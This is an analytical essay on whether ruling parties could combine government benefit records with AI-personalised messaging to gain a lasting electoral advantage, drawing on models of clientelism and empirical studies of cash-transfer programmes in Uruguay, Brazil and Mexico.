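# Government Benefit Records, AI-Personalised Persuasion and the Entrenchment of Ruling Parties

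## What the question is, and the ideas it rests on

Governments keep beneficiary records, which show who receives which pension, cash transfer, tax relief or health service, and usually include contact details and facts about the household. The incumbent, meaning the party or leader in government when an election is held, is therefore well placed to obtain a list of voters who depend on the state for some benefit. Political scientists have long studied how parties use public benefits to win votes. Generative AI adds a cheap way to write to each person on such a list separately, or to hold individual conversations with all of them at once. It is an open question whether an incumbent that uses generative AI with beneficiary records gains an advantage over its rivals, whether the advantage lasts beyond one election, and which laws could prevent it.

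A ruling party wants the vote of a pensioner who rents a small flat. The state knows her name, her phone number, the size of her pension and the date it approved her housing grant. In a printed letter, the party can greet her by name, state the new amount of her pension and ask for her support, but everyone else on the pension roll gets nearly the same page, and she has nobody to ask if she has a question. A recorded call can use a familiar voice, and synthetic audio can now add her name, but she still only listens. The Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in noted in *INC uses manipulated audio over WhatsApp* that, during state elections in Rajasthan, the Congress party used the voice of its candidate Ashok Gehlot for WhatsApp messages that addressed each voter by name.

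A voter who receives a message from a conversational AI system can reply, for example to say that her housing grant is two months late. If the system has access to her file, it can find the payment, explain the delay, offer to follow it up, ask what else worries her and then bring up the election. It can also store her answers for the next message. Campaigns already use AI to hold conversations with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes American platforms that train bots to sound like a candidate, run personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns experimenting with such texts to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. These conversations don't require government files, but an incumbent could add them, and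 some incumbents have already used government data in political outreach. Indian outreach in 2024 used chatbots and AI calls and drew on beneficiary databases, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation (2026), and Hungary's government sent political emails in 2022 to people who had registered for a COVID-19 vaccine.

### What the records contain and who holds them

WIEGO (2024), a research network on informal workers, defines a beneficiary registry as the actual list of people in a particular programme. *Integrating Data and Information Management for Social Protection* (Barca, 2017) explains that a social registry is wider, with data on households that might qualify for help, whether or not they receive any yet. A campaign would have reason to want both, because the social registry also shows who has a need that no programme has met. By 2024, 62 countries ran social registries covering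 1.1 billion people, according to the World Bank's *Social Registries as Digital Platforms for Inclusive Service Delivery* (2025). Brazil's connects 94.5 million people to more than 60 federal programmes.

Separate files can be combined into one profile when they carry the same identity number. India uses Aadhaar, a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints and iris scans, and had generated about 1.3 billion of them by November 2022. In the Influence Industry Project's *Government data in political hands* (2023), the journalist Srinivas Kodali describes state governments using Aadhaar to see whether a household gets a ration or a pension and what its electricity and water bills are. The agency that issues the numbers told India's Supreme Court that no government body could build such a complete profile. Roughly 60% of voters had also linked Aadhaar to their voter registration by early 2023, which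 in principle connects the welfare files to the electoral roll. The profiles can be wrong, since Kodali puts errors in Aadhaar data at one and a half times those in the electoral database.

Officials link files for ordinary reasons. Barca lists simpler applications, faster help in emergencies and the detection of duplicate claims. Iraq's labour ministry joined the lists of several programmes, found duplicates and removed about 57,000 of 120,000 households in Baghdad from its rolls. Barca also lists risks, including misuse of the data and a "surveillance state".

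A government holds these records because it pays the benefits. People who want a pension must give it accurate details and have a reason to tell it when they move. A challenger has to canvass, buy commercial data or ask voters to volunteer the same facts. But the government and the governing party are different bodies. The Internet Freedom Foundation argued in The Wire that parties are non-governmental organisations and should not have unchecked access to state databases. In a federal country, an opposition party may also govern a state or province and hold its records, so the national incumbent is not always the only party with a list.

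### The main terms, and the cases that strain them

A programmatic benefit goes to people under published rules, whatever their politics. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning, Nazareno and colleagues, 2013) requires that the criteria be formal and public, and that they actually decide who gets what. Mexico's Progresa met both requirements. It paid cash to mothers in the poorest fifth of households if they kept their children in school and took them for medical check-ups, and audits showed that recipients closely matched the rules. An emergency food programme in Argentina also had rules, but local politicians altered the lists of recipients to win votes. The political scientist Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro found such interference in 85 of the 127 municipalities she studied.

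Clientelism means giving or withholding benefits in return for political support. *Clientelism* (Hicken, 2011), a review of the field, found that every definition in the literature includes this condition. A clientelist wants to know whether you voted for him, while a politician who targets benefits in other ways wants to know whether you are poor, farm or live in the district. Thaksin Shinawatra courted poor rural voters in Thailand with a cheap health scheme, but the scheme was programmatic rather than clientelist because people in constituencies that backed the opposition could also get the health card.

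Singapore is harder to classify. In the 1980s its government began to count votes by ward, roughly one apartment block, and blocks that supported the opposition could expect to come last for housing improvements. A minister told reporters in 1985 that the ruling party's constituencies came first because most people there had supported it. The criterion was public and the government acted on it, so the policy comes close to passing both of the tests that Stokes and colleagues set, yet it penalised people for how they and their neighbours voted. The definition needs the words "whatever their politics" to exclude such cases. In a milder case, a government may give a marginal town priority for grants, and the residents can then vote as they please without losing anything. Stokes and colleagues treat this as partisan bias that works through goodwill, whereas a clientelist party also relies on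 the voter's fear of punishment.

Credit claiming is telling recipients that a particular leader or party gave them a benefit. The benefit need not be conditional, and the claim need not be true. *Foreign Aid and Undeserved Credit Claiming* (Cruz and Schneider, 2017) analyses local politicians who improve their chances of re-election by taking credit for aid they did not control. *Credit Claiming by Labeling*, on a related practice, mentions a mayor who put his name on rice, and says such gestures may repel voters as well as attract them.

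Now suppose that in election month the pensioner gets a neutrally worded text, signed by the prime minister, with the new amount of her pension, the date of the rise and a number to call. The state owes her those facts. The signature gives her no information she needs, which is a good reason to count it as credit claiming and the rest as administration. The timing is harder to judge, because pensions also rise in election years for ordinary reasons such as inflation. SabrangIndia's *A shadow over elections* describes a real case that went further. An open letter in which India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, praised his government's achievements reached phones in March 2024, in the same days that the Election Commission announced the election.

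A message's wording and context can determine whether it is credit claiming or clientelism. "Your housing grant is safe only with us" is a fair campaign claim if the opposition has published a plan to abolish the grant. If there is no such plan and the message includes a pensioner's file number, she could reasonably take it to mean that her grant depends on her vote.

Whether a client believes in the condition depends on monitoring, which means finding out whether or how people voted, or making them believe that the party can find out. Under a secret ballot, parties rely on indirect signs. Hicken's examples are whether a client attends rallies, whether she comes to the polls and which sticker is in her window. A text message stating the exact amount of her last payment is a borderline case of monitoring. The sender may have meant nothing by it, but it shows her that the party can see one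 government file about her, and she may suspect that it can see others.

Microtargeting means using data about a person or a small group to choose which message to send them, while personalisation means changing the message itself to fit facts about the individual. A standard text about pensions that goes only to pensioners is microtargeting. The Gehlot recordings were only slightly personalised. An AI system that adapts to what a pensioner types is also personalising, even if it started with only her phone number, so any challenger with a phone list can do this too.

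Entrenchment is an advantage that makes an incumbent hard to remove over several elections, even after it loses support. A party that wins four elections in a row because most voters like its pension policy is popular, but the wins alone don't show that it is entrenched. Hicken points out that popularity and entrenchment are hard to tell apart from outside, since a party may dominate because it is the most credible provider of what voters value, or because taking votes from it is so hard that serious challengers have stopped trying.

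### Persuading, mobilising and excluding

A party can put the same records to three uses. The first is to persuade recipients who might vote either way, so the party wants to know what they have received, what they still need and what annoys them. Conversation should help most with this use, because a pensioner whose grant is late has an objection that a standard letter would not answer.

Mobilising means getting existing supporters to vote. It involves little argument and consists mostly of reminders, directions to the polling station and offers of a lift. A benefit file doesn't reliably identify supporters, because many people who draw a pension dislike the government. The party therefore has to combine the file with its own membership lists, past canvassing or the answers people give to a chatbot.

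To threaten or exclude opponents, an official needs a list of who they are and some power over their payments. AI adds little, because a spreadsheet would be enough. Linked registries make the threat larger, however. Barca raises the risk that a household could be excluded from all social schemes at the same time. She has administrative failure in mind more than malice, but an official could also cause such an exclusion deliberately.

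The pensioner's late grant shows how hard these uses can be to tell apart. If the party's AI assistant follows up on late grants for anyone who complains, it is providing what American legislators call constituency service, which is help for every resident regardless of politics. If supporters' grants are processed first, everyone else waits longer because of their politics. The pensioner's conversation with the assistant would read the same in both cases, so only a comparison across thousands of files, which the government holds, would reveal the difference.

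Privacy also weakens a safeguard that courts have relied on, because a political opponent cannot comment on a promise that an AI system makes to one voter in private. In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a candidate's promise of a material benefit to all taxpayers was not vote buying. Part of its reasoning, which Stokes and colleagues quote, was that he had spoken "openly, subject to the comment and criticism of his political opponent".

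### Five conditions for a lasting advantage

For records and AI together to entrench an incumbent by winning people over, five things have to hold.

1. The party gets the records, or gets the government to send messages on its behalf. The evidence is documentary: information requests, court files, police investigations, leaked databases. Law bears on it directly, above all purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which an authority collected it.
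2. The messages reach people. Phone numbers go stale and people block senders. Delivery and reply rates help here, and so do field trials that report an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to receive a message, including those it never reached.
3. The messages change votes. Experiments can randomly assign people to talk with an AI system, but an experiment that measures opinions or intentions leaves a gap to the ballot box. Studies of real benefit programmes can use election results, though most of those programmes involved no AI.
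4. Rivals cannot match them. Prices and products are evidence on this point. The chief executive of one platform told NPR that many of his clients were running for office, so the chatbot itself is for sale to challengers. What they may lack is the file, and experiments that test the same message with and without personal data can estimate what the file is worth. Formal models help to work out how rivals would respond.
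5. The gain survives to later elections. No persuasion experiment runs for ten years, so the evidence has to come from the history of parties that ruled for a long time, including those that had every advantage of office and lost anyway.

The number of votes gained shrinks quickly if any factor is small, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the list has 10 million people, 40% of them read the messages, and the messages change the votes of 2% of those readers, which gives 80,000 votes. If rivals win back three quarters of these with their own chatbots, 20,000 are left, and if half of those fade before the next election, the lasting gain is 10,000. That could decide a close race, but it could not keep an incumbent in office after losing the country's support. The gain would be much larger if the messages changed more votes and rivals did not respond, so the size of each factor matters more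 than whether the mechanism exists at all.

Unlike persuasion, a threat to exclude people from benefits can work without a convincing argument, and it can spread by rumour to people who never got a message. Rivals can buy the same chatbot and perhaps assemble a decent list, but they cannot stop the pensioner's housing grant while they are out of office.

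## What models of clientelism and persuasion predict

Under a secret ballot, a party that tells a pensioner her housing grant depends on her vote cannot see how she votes. She can take the grant, vote for the opposition and say that she did as the party asked. The party can also promise her the grant before the election and withhold it afterwards. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes, 2005) criticised earlier models of vote buying for not explaining why either side would keep its word. If the two sides deal with each other only once, neither has a reason to, so the party gives nothing and the voter votes as she would have done anyway.

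Stokes answers that the party and its voters deal with each other repeatedly. She studied Argentina, where Peronist party workers often live for decades among the voters they look after. They can't see anyone's ballot, but they can make a fair guess at how someone voted and withhold favours later. One Peronist organiser, asked how she treated a man she suspected of voting for another party, answered, "He's dead. He died, forever." In Stokes's model, the party likewise never helps a voter again if it catches her defecting once.

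The rule works only on some voters. A loyal supporter can't credibly threaten to vote against her own party forever, so the party doesn't need to reward her. A firm opponent would rather lose the benefit than vote for the party. This leaves people who are indifferent or mildly opposed. Among them, the party should prefer the poor, who value a bag of food more than voting for a rival they like slightly better.

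### When a voter complies

Suppose a voter gets a benefit b in each period, with one election per period. Voting against her preference lowers her welfare by c, in the same units as b. She values the next period at a fraction d of this one. If she votes against the party, it catches her with probability p and permanently ends her benefit.

If she always complies, she gets b − c every period, which is worth V = (b − c)/(1 − d) today. If she defects once, she gets b now and avoids the cost. With probability 1 − p the party fails to notice, and she returns to complying from the next period. She therefore complies if

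V ≥ b + d(1 − p)V,

and substituting for V and rearranging gives

c ≤ dpb/(1 − d + dp).

Stokes's condition has the same multiplier on b. In her version, c is the distance between the two parties' positions multiplied by the voter's distance from the midpoint between them, so votes become easier to buy as the parties become more alike. With b = 100, the highest cost that a voter will bear is:

| Chance of being caught (p) | Patient voter (d = 0.9) | Impatient voter (d = 0.5) |
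|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 33 |
| 1 | 90 | 50 |

For a patient voter, the first small chance of detection matters most. Going from no chance to a 5% chance raises the limit from 0 to 31, while going from 50% to 100% adds only 8. Even certain detection doesn't bring the limit to 100, because a defector always collects one last benefit before the party cuts her off. Threats work much less well on people who discount the future heavily, and most people have some reason to do so when elections are four or five years apart.

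Stokes also assumes that the party can keep handing out benefits when it is out of office. This fits the Peronists and Peru's APRA, which both spent more time in opposition than in power and could draw on donors or savings from their time in government. It doesn't fit an incumbent that threatens to withhold a state pension, because a defeated government no longer controls the pension office. If the next government would pay everyone by the rules, the voter should discount the threat by the chance that the incumbent loses. With d = 0.9 and p = 0.2, she will bear a cost of 64 if the incumbent is certain to stay in office, 54 if its chance of winning each election is 95%, and only 14 if its chance is 50%. Threats to state benefits are therefore much more effective when a party looks unbeatable than when people think it could lose.

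Stokes tested the model on a survey of 1,920 Argentine voters in 2001 and 2002. Argentine parties printed their own ballot papers, and a voter could take one from a party worker or pick one up inside the booth. Stokes estimated that a very poor Peronist sympathiser had a 13% chance of both receiving a reward and admitting that it influenced her vote if a party worker had given her the ballot, against 7% if she had found it in the booth. This fits the prediction about monitoring, although party workers may simply have taken ballots to the people they were already rewarding. The model fits less well with the finding that nearly 60% of those who got Peronist handouts called the party "good", since under the model a party shouldn't waste food on people who already like it.

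### Paying people to turn out

One explanation, from Nichter's *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?* (2008), is that parties reward supporters for voting when they would otherwise stay at home. The party then only has to check whether they voted, which is much easier than learning whom they chose. For example, Stokes describes polling stations in Indian villages where party agents know every voter by sight and can report who came.

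The same condition covers this case if c is the trouble of going to the polls and p is the chance that the party notices an absence. Suppose c is 10 for a supporter. If the party notices nine absences in ten, a benefit of about 11 per period is enough to get her to vote. If c is also 10 for a mild opponent asked to switch her vote, but the party would catch only one defector in twenty, it would have to offer her about 32 per period.

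Parties can also pay people not to vote. In the model of *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot*, the cheapest plan under a secret ballot is to pay lukewarm supporters to vote and lukewarm opponents to stay at home, and secrecy may even make an election cheaper to buy. The same reasoning applies to threats. An official who can't tell how a pensioner voted may still know that she voted, and could punish her for that.

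The evidence on turnout buying is mixed. In 2004 Venezuela's government faced a referendum on removing President Hugo Chávez. It compiled a database of 12.4 million voters, known as Maisanta, and gave local party activists software to search it. Activists could look up a voter by name or identity number and see whether she had signed a petition against Chávez or one against opposition deputies, whether the government considered her an abstainer, and whether she took part in certain social programmes. If the government had mainly been buying turnout, supporters who tended to abstain should have received the most. Stokes and colleagues linked 483 survey respondents to the database and estimated that supporters who voted reliably had a 30% chance of being in one of two education programmes that paid cash, against 13% for supporters who tended to abstain. The sample was small and the margins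 of error were wide, but Argentina, where voting is compulsory, poses a similar problem for Nichter's account.

Reviews that pool many studies also find that turnout buying has no effect on turnout. Greene (2025), in *The Machine Works*, attributes this finding to measurement, because surveys and experiments often combine payments to vote, payments to stay at home and payments to switch sides, and the effects of the first two cancel out.

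### Brokers who keep the money

Stokes and colleagues explain the gifts to loyal voters differently. Party leaders don't know who in a neighbourhood is poor, loyal or wavering, so they rely on brokers, local organisers who know these things. In the model, leaders can see how many people a broker brings to a rally but not what those people think. Brokers compete by building large networks, and the cheapest people to recruit are poor voters who already like the party. Leaders hire the broker with the largest network, who then decides how much to spend on voters and how much to keep. She keeps more when her work has little effect on whether the party wins.

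Stokes and colleagues surveyed about 800 brokers in Argentina. Nearly 80% said they would know if a neighbour they dealt with often had voted for the other side. More than 90% of those who answered a question about their colleagues said that at least some brokers kept benefits meant for voters, and the most common estimate was that half of brokers did. Brokers most often said that half of the people they had helped were already party sympathisers.

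Suppose a party gives a broker 100 food parcels. If she keeps 20 and gives 40 to people who would have voted for the party anyway, only the other 40 can change a vote. She will probably tell headquarters that all 100 went to grateful families. If the leaders complain, she can threaten to take her voters to a rival.

Each broker can know only so many people well, so a party that wants to reach ten times as many voters needs about ten times as many brokers. Newspaper and radio campaigns are expensive to start, but reaching one more voter costs almost nothing. Stokes and colleagues therefore predict that leaders will move away from clientelism as electorates grow and direct communication gets cheaper, and use this to help explain why vote buying declined in Britain.

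### What records and AI could change

If cheaper direct communication weakens clientelism, AI should weaken it by making that communication much cheaper. But this prediction rests on the assumptions that cheap messages are impersonal and that only brokers know voters individually. With beneficiary records and a conversational AI system, party leaders could talk to each person about their own circumstances without paying for another broker.

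A ruling party could also bypass brokers when handing out benefits. Brokers cannot keep any of a transfer that goes straight from the treasury to a recipient's bank account. Where the party still used brokers, it could have a chatbot ask recipients whether their food had arrived and compare the answers with the brokers' reports. Targeting would also become easier, because benefit files show who is poor, and poverty is a rough guide to how much a voter values b.

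Learning what a voter thinks (c in the model) is harder. A conversation may reveal it, for example when a pensioner complains for ten minutes about the government's hospital policy. But people who expect rewards have reasons to mislead the party. About two thirds of the Argentine brokers said that many or some of their neighbours pretended they would vote for the party only in return for a benefit. Most brokers thought they could easily tell who was pretending, because they had known these people for years. An AI system working from a pensioner's file and a few text messages would probably be easier to fool.

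Even an excellent guess about her preferences doesn't reveal her vote. Suppose a model uses her age, address, benefits and chatbot answers to estimate that she is 70% likely to support the opposition. On election day she gives in to the party's threat and votes for the government. Nothing in the model's data has changed, so the estimate is still 70%. If the party cuts off benefits for everyone above 60%, it will punish her however she votes, so she has no reason to comply.

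To include such mistakes in the condition, let q be the chance that the party cuts off a voter who complied. The largest sacrifice she will accept is then d(p − q)b/(1 − d + dp). When b = 100, d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the limit is about 82 if q is 0 and 33 if q is 0.3. If the party acts on predictions alone, q equals p and the limit is zero, so better prediction can help the party choose whom to approach but doesn't give the voter a reason to comply.

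Some political acts leave a record, however. The Maisanta database listed people who had signed a petition, so its users did not have to guess who opposed Chávez. An activist with such a list can reward or punish people based on whether they signed, although the list does not show how they voted. Results for small areas, such as Singapore's counts by apartment block, also give partial information about how residents voted. A threat against a whole block gives each resident little reason of her own to switch, because her vote barely changes the block's total, but it does give her neighbours a reason to put pressure on her.

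A voter's choice depends on what she believes p to be. In a survey of four Argentine provinces in 2003, 37% of respondents thought that party workers could find out how people voted. A pensioner who receives a message quoting her last payment to the penny might think that a computer system could find out too. Since the limit rises fastest when p is low, a party could gain a good deal from a vague fear that it knows how people vote. Keeping up that fear is harder, because if people defect and nothing happens to them, their neighbours will hear about it. If the party punishes people at random to look well informed, q rises and obedience no longer protects them.

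### Benefits that arrive by rule

The same computer systems could also remove the threat. In the condition, b is only the part of the benefit that the party can stop. Suppose a pensioner gets 500 a month by law, and a local official can decide only whether she also gets a supplement of 20. At d = 0.9 and p = 0.2, she would bear a cost of about 13 to protect the supplement, against more than 320 if the official controlled the whole pension. A system that automatically pays everyone who meets published criteria leaves a clientelist party very little to trade, however much it knows about her. The party can still claim credit for the pension, but it then has to rely on goodwill or argument.

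A benefit promised under national rules isn't always provided automatically. India's rural employment scheme promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year on demand, but in practice village councils rationed it. Bhattacharya, Kar and Nandi (2021), in *Asymmetric networks, clientelism and their impacts*, surveyed 3,454 households in 36 villages in 2013. They asked whom each household relied on for jobs, loans, advice or access to officials, and classed as patrons the households that provided such help to many others without getting it back. Households that depended on a patron got more days of work, and the difference was about 31% of the average number of days. Links between equals, such as friends who helped each other, made no significant difference. These are correlations, and apart from the advantage for clients the scheme reached the poor reasonably well, but they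 suggest that local patrons still influenced who got work despite the national rules.

Discretion can also vary between offices. In *Curbing Clientelism in Argentina*, an official who administered social programmes described her office to Weitz-Shapiro as "very independent", though local politicians interfered with food aid in many other municipalities. A government can also add people back into an automated system, as Andhra Pradesh did with volunteers who delivered benefits door to door. Where computers make the payments, someone still chooses which claims to check for fraud and which complaints to answer first. To judge whether automation has weakened clientelism, one would have to know who can stop or delay a payment and whether recipients can appeal to someone outside the party's control.

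### Rulers who can shape opinion

An incumbent that can't threaten voters may still try to change what they want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how rulers would do this as AI makes persuasion cheaper. The public chooses between two policies. In each period the ruling elite learns which policy it wants, and it can enact that policy only if at least half the public supports it. Enacting it is worth H to the elite. The elite can shift public support, but the cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10. The model covers any means of shifting support, and Kunievsky mentions schooling, media and rewards for compliance as well as AI.

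With a single elite, opinion drifts towards an even split. The elite may want the other policy next time, and a divided public costs little to tip either way, so building a large majority is never worthwhile. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull", though polarisation here means only that opinion is close to 50–50, whether or not the two halves dislike each other. Cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift. Suppose that H is 100 and that moving opinion by a distance x costs 10,000x², so 10 points (x = 0.1) cost 100. An elite with no future to consider would pay to move opinion by up to 10 points. If AI cut the cost by three quarters, the elite would pay to move opinion by up to 20 points, because that would now cost 100.

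Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy and alternates in power with the first. A divided public is now risky for the incumbent, because the rival can shift the majority at the same low cost. If the rival is able to move opinion by 10 points, the incumbent may want to raise support for its policy to 60%, where the rival won't try to reverse it. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions. But cheaper persuasion also lets the rival move opinion further. In Kunievsky's simulations, when costs are low enough for both sides, neither can build a majority that the other won't overturn, and opinion again settles near an even split.

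This result depends on the assumption that both elites face the same costs. In the two-period version, starting from an even split, the rival's reach is the distance at which its cost equals H. With equal costs, moving opinion just beyond that reach also costs the incumbent H. Locking in opinion this way can bring the incumbent at most one more success later, which is worth less than H today, so it isn't worth the cost.

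The calculation changes if the incumbent can persuade people at a lower cost than its rival, a case that Kunievsky does not model. If the rival's cost stays at 10,000x² and the incumbent's falls to 2,500x², pushing support from 50% to 60% costs the incumbent 25. If the incumbent values the next period at 0.9 of this one and has an even chance of still wanting the same policy, the lock is worth 45, so building it is worthwhile. With these values, the incumbent builds a lock whenever its costs are less than 45% of its rival's, so records that made its messages only slightly more persuasive wouldn't be enough.

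Access to the records wouldn't necessarily create such a gap either. Each elite in the model acts only while it governs, so records that pass from one government to the next would help both in turn. A lasting difference could arise if one party used the records for campaigning and its successor obeyed the law and refused. It could also arise if the outgoing party kept a copy, together with years of chatbot conversations that the new government didn't have.

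Kunievsky makes two further assumptions that favour the party in power. The first is that only the ruling elite can move opinion in a given period, whereas real challengers campaign at the same time and can buy the same AI tools. The second is that opinion stays where the ruler leaves it. If half of the incumbent's ten-point gain faded before the rival took over, support would stand at 55%, and the rival could undo the rest at a cost of 25.

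The model also can't show a party holding on to office, because the two elites alternate on a fixed schedule whatever the public thinks. They can, however, lock in a policy. For example, a government might lose the next election but have built so much support for a housing grant that its successor wouldn't dare to abolish it.

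## Studies of whether benefits and clientelist appeals win votes

The more convincing studies of how many votes a benefit wins compare recipients with people who missed out for reasons that had nothing to do with politics, such as a lottery or a score slightly over the eligibility limit. Comparing recipients with everyone else is unreliable because recipients are usually poorer, and poor people may have preferred the ruling party anyway. The government may also have sent money to its strongholds, or to places where it was afraid of losing.

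Most of these studies concern conditional cash transfers, such as Mexico's Progresa and Brazil's Bolsa Família, which pay poor families that meet conditions like school attendance. Both programmes pay families directly under published rules, so researchers can use them to test whether a party can win votes with money it can't easily take away from individual opponents.

### A cut-off score in Uruguay

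The Frente Amplio, a left-wing coalition, first took office in Uruguay in March 2005, after a severe economic crisis. It quickly launched PANES, a temporary programme for the poorest households. PANES paid each household about $70 a month, more than half of applicants' average reported income, and gave most households a debit card for food. About 189,000 households applied and 102,000 were accepted, nearly a tenth of all households in Uruguay.

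Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2009), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, relied on how the government chose recipients. Interviewers visited applicants and recorded details such as their schooling, their type of toilet and whether they owned a refrigerator. University researchers turned the answers into a score that predicted each household's income, and the government admitted households that scored below a threshold. The researchers wrote the formula months after the interviews, so neither families nor interviewers could have tailored the answers to it.

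Families just below and just above the threshold are nearly alike, while families far below it differ from those far above it in many ways that could affect their politics. Suppose the threshold is 100 and two families score 99 and 101, perhaps because a parent in the second had one more year of schooling. Only the first family gets the money. If support for the government changes gradually as scores rise but drops suddenly at 100, the programme is the most likely cause of the drop, because nothing else changes at exactly that point. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

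To measure the drop, let N be a household's score minus the threshold, and let D be 1 for households below the threshold and 0 for the others. Manacorda and colleagues estimated

support = a + βD + f(N) + D·g(N) + error,

where f and g are straight lines or curves that equal zero at the threshold. They account for the gradual link between poverty and political views, which may differ on the two sides. What remains is β, the size of the jump at the threshold itself.

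In a survey about 18 months after the programme began, families near the threshold said whether the current government was worse than the previous one, the same or better. Manacorda and colleagues scored these answers as 0, ½ and 1, and had usable data from 1,942 households. The average score was about 0.91 among eligible households and 0.77 among ineligible ones. The jump was 11 to 14 points, depending on the form of f and g. It came mainly from people who would otherwise have rated the two governments the same, with only a small fall in support for the opposition.

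These results measure opinions rather than votes, because Uruguay held no national election in those years and the ministry in charge thought that asking about voting intentions would look improper. The gap was still 8 to 12 points in a second survey in early 2008, after PANES had ended, which is evidence against the possibility that families might have praised the government because it was paying them. By then, households on both sides of the old threshold were equally likely to receive the programme that replaced PANES, but the former PANES families still had their food cards while the others were waiting for theirs. The second survey also came only three months after the payments stopped, which Zucco notes in *When Payouts Pay Off* (2013) is too soon to say much about lasting loyalty.

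Gratitude is one explanation for the gap, but Manacorda and colleagues show that another fits about as well. Poorly informed voters may have treated the transfer as evidence that the government cares about people like them. The Frente Amplio had never governed, so poor families learned something new from a large payment in its first year. If this explanation is right, a party in office for ten years should gain much less from its next transfer, and even less from a letter about a transfer that people already receive.

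### Who gets the credit in Brazil

Zucco studied what happens when a cash transfer continues after the government that created it leaves office. Brazil's first national transfers began under President Fernando Henrique Cardoso of the centre-right PSDB. His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party, merged and expanded them as Bolsa Família from 2003. By 2006 the programme covered more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population.

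Brazil didn't allocate places on the programme by lottery, so Zucco built a comparison from data on more than 5,500 municipalities. He predicted how many families in each would be on the programme from its development, its past voting, the official estimate of need and other facts. He then compared municipalities with similar predictions but different actual coverage. The comparison is valid only if the remaining differences in coverage are unrelated to politics, which he couldn't prove from the data.

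In the 2002 election, each additional percentage point of families receiving the transfers was associated with about 0.12 points more of the vote for the PSDB's candidate, who lost. In 2010, the figure was 0.18 points for Dilma Rousseff, Lula's chosen successor. Where one family in five received the transfer, this amounts to 2.4 points in 2002 and 3.6 in 2010. The 2010 estimate may be too high, because being in government also helped the Workers' Party in poor areas. When Zucco controlled for the party's 2006 vote, the estimate fell to 0.08 points, although this control also removes some of the programme's earlier effect.

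Surveys showed a similar pattern. Among the poorest voters in 2006, recipients had a 79% chance of voting for Lula, against 61% for comparable people outside the programme. In 2010 the figures for Rousseff were 64% and 53%. Fear of losing the money probably doesn't explain the difference, since fewer than one voter in ten thought any of the three main candidates would shrink or end the programme.

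The credit went to whoever held the presidency, not to the rest of their party. Zucco found no noticeable effect on how many people identified with the governing party or on its results in legislative elections. He also cites Mexican exit polls with the same pattern. In 2000, Progresa recipients were 17% more likely to support the ruling PRI. In 2006, after its rival, the PAN, had won the presidency and kept the programme, recipients were 11% more likely to support the PAN. A party that loses office can therefore also lose the credit for a programme it created.

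Benefits sometimes earn politicians little credit. Manacorda and colleagues report that, in the United States, Levitt and Snyder found that federal spending on things such as roads helped members of the House of Representatives win votes, but transfers to individuals had no such effect. Baumgartner's *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* reports that larger benefits in Brazil raised turnout but brought incumbents little lasting reward, while voters seem to punish incumbents for taking benefits away. If so, a government that has already expanded a programme could lose more votes by cutting it than it could gain by reminding people of it.

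### The dispute over Mexico's Progresa

Mexico's Progresa programme seemed ideal for testing whether benefits win votes, because the government randomised when villages joined. Of the 506 poor villages it selected in seven states, 320 joined in September 1998 and the other 186 in January 2000. By the presidential election in July 2000, the early villages had been in the programme for 21 months and the late ones for six. An average family received about $35 a month, roughly a quarter of what a poor rural household earned without the programme.

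De La O's *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (2013) compared the election results of the two groups. The first column of figures below gives her estimates in percentage points, as shares of all adults, and the second gives the 95% ranges calculated from her standard errors.

| Outcome in 2000 | Early minus late | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | +5.3 | −0.6 to 11.2 |
| PRI (in government) | +3.7 | 0.8 to 6.6 |
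| PAN (opposition) | +0.7 | −1.7 to 3.1 |
| PRD (opposition) | +0.2 | −2.5 to 2.9 |

Since the opposition parties' vote did not fall, De La O concluded that Progresa had brought PRI supporters to the polls rather than converted its opponents. This is the simplest explanation, but precinct totals can't establish it, because they could look the same if some opposition voters switched to the PRI while other opposition supporters who usually stayed at home turned out.

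De La O also considered whether recipients had voted out of fear. Both groups were receiving money by July 2000, so a threat to stop it should have worked on both. Threats could explain a higher PRI vote in the early villages only if local party workers had threatened those villages and spared the late ones. She found no sign that the parties had treated the two groups differently, and the parties sent similar numbers of observers to polling stations in both.

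The study's weak point was the link between villages and votes. Mexico reports election results by precinct, so De La O had to match villages to precincts, and she placed all but four of the 506 villages in 465 precincts. The average village in the experiment had 260 inhabitants, while the average precinct had about 2,000, spread over six villages. Most of the other villages in these precincts had not taken part in the lottery and joined Progresa on the ordinary timetable. As a result, 86% of the recipient households in the early precincts had enrolled early, but so had 52% of those in the late precincts.

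To allow for this overlap, De La O divided the lottery's effect by the 34-percentage-point difference it had made to early enrolment. By this estimate, if all recipient households in a precinct had joined early instead of late, the PRI's vote would have been 10.8 points higher and turnout 15.6 points higher. Those are very large effects for 15 extra months of a programme that both groups already had.

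De La O also needed to know how many adults lived in each precinct, because she divided votes by the whole adult population rather than by the number of registered voters. Progresa asked mothers for an identity card, usually the one issued by the electoral authority, so joining could itself have raised registration. An error in a precinct's population would change its calculated turnout and every party's vote share, and such errors could easily occur. She matched villages to precincts by name, but mapping software placed 27 of the villages elsewhere, and one precinct appeared to have 550,473 inhabitants. She excluded that precinct and two other outliers, and reported that including them made no difference.

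Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, reanalysed the Progresa experiment with corrected data and different statistical methods and found no effect on support for the incumbent. *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending and voting preferences*, a later presentation, attributes the change in the result to coding and matching errors in merging the Progresa data with the election results.

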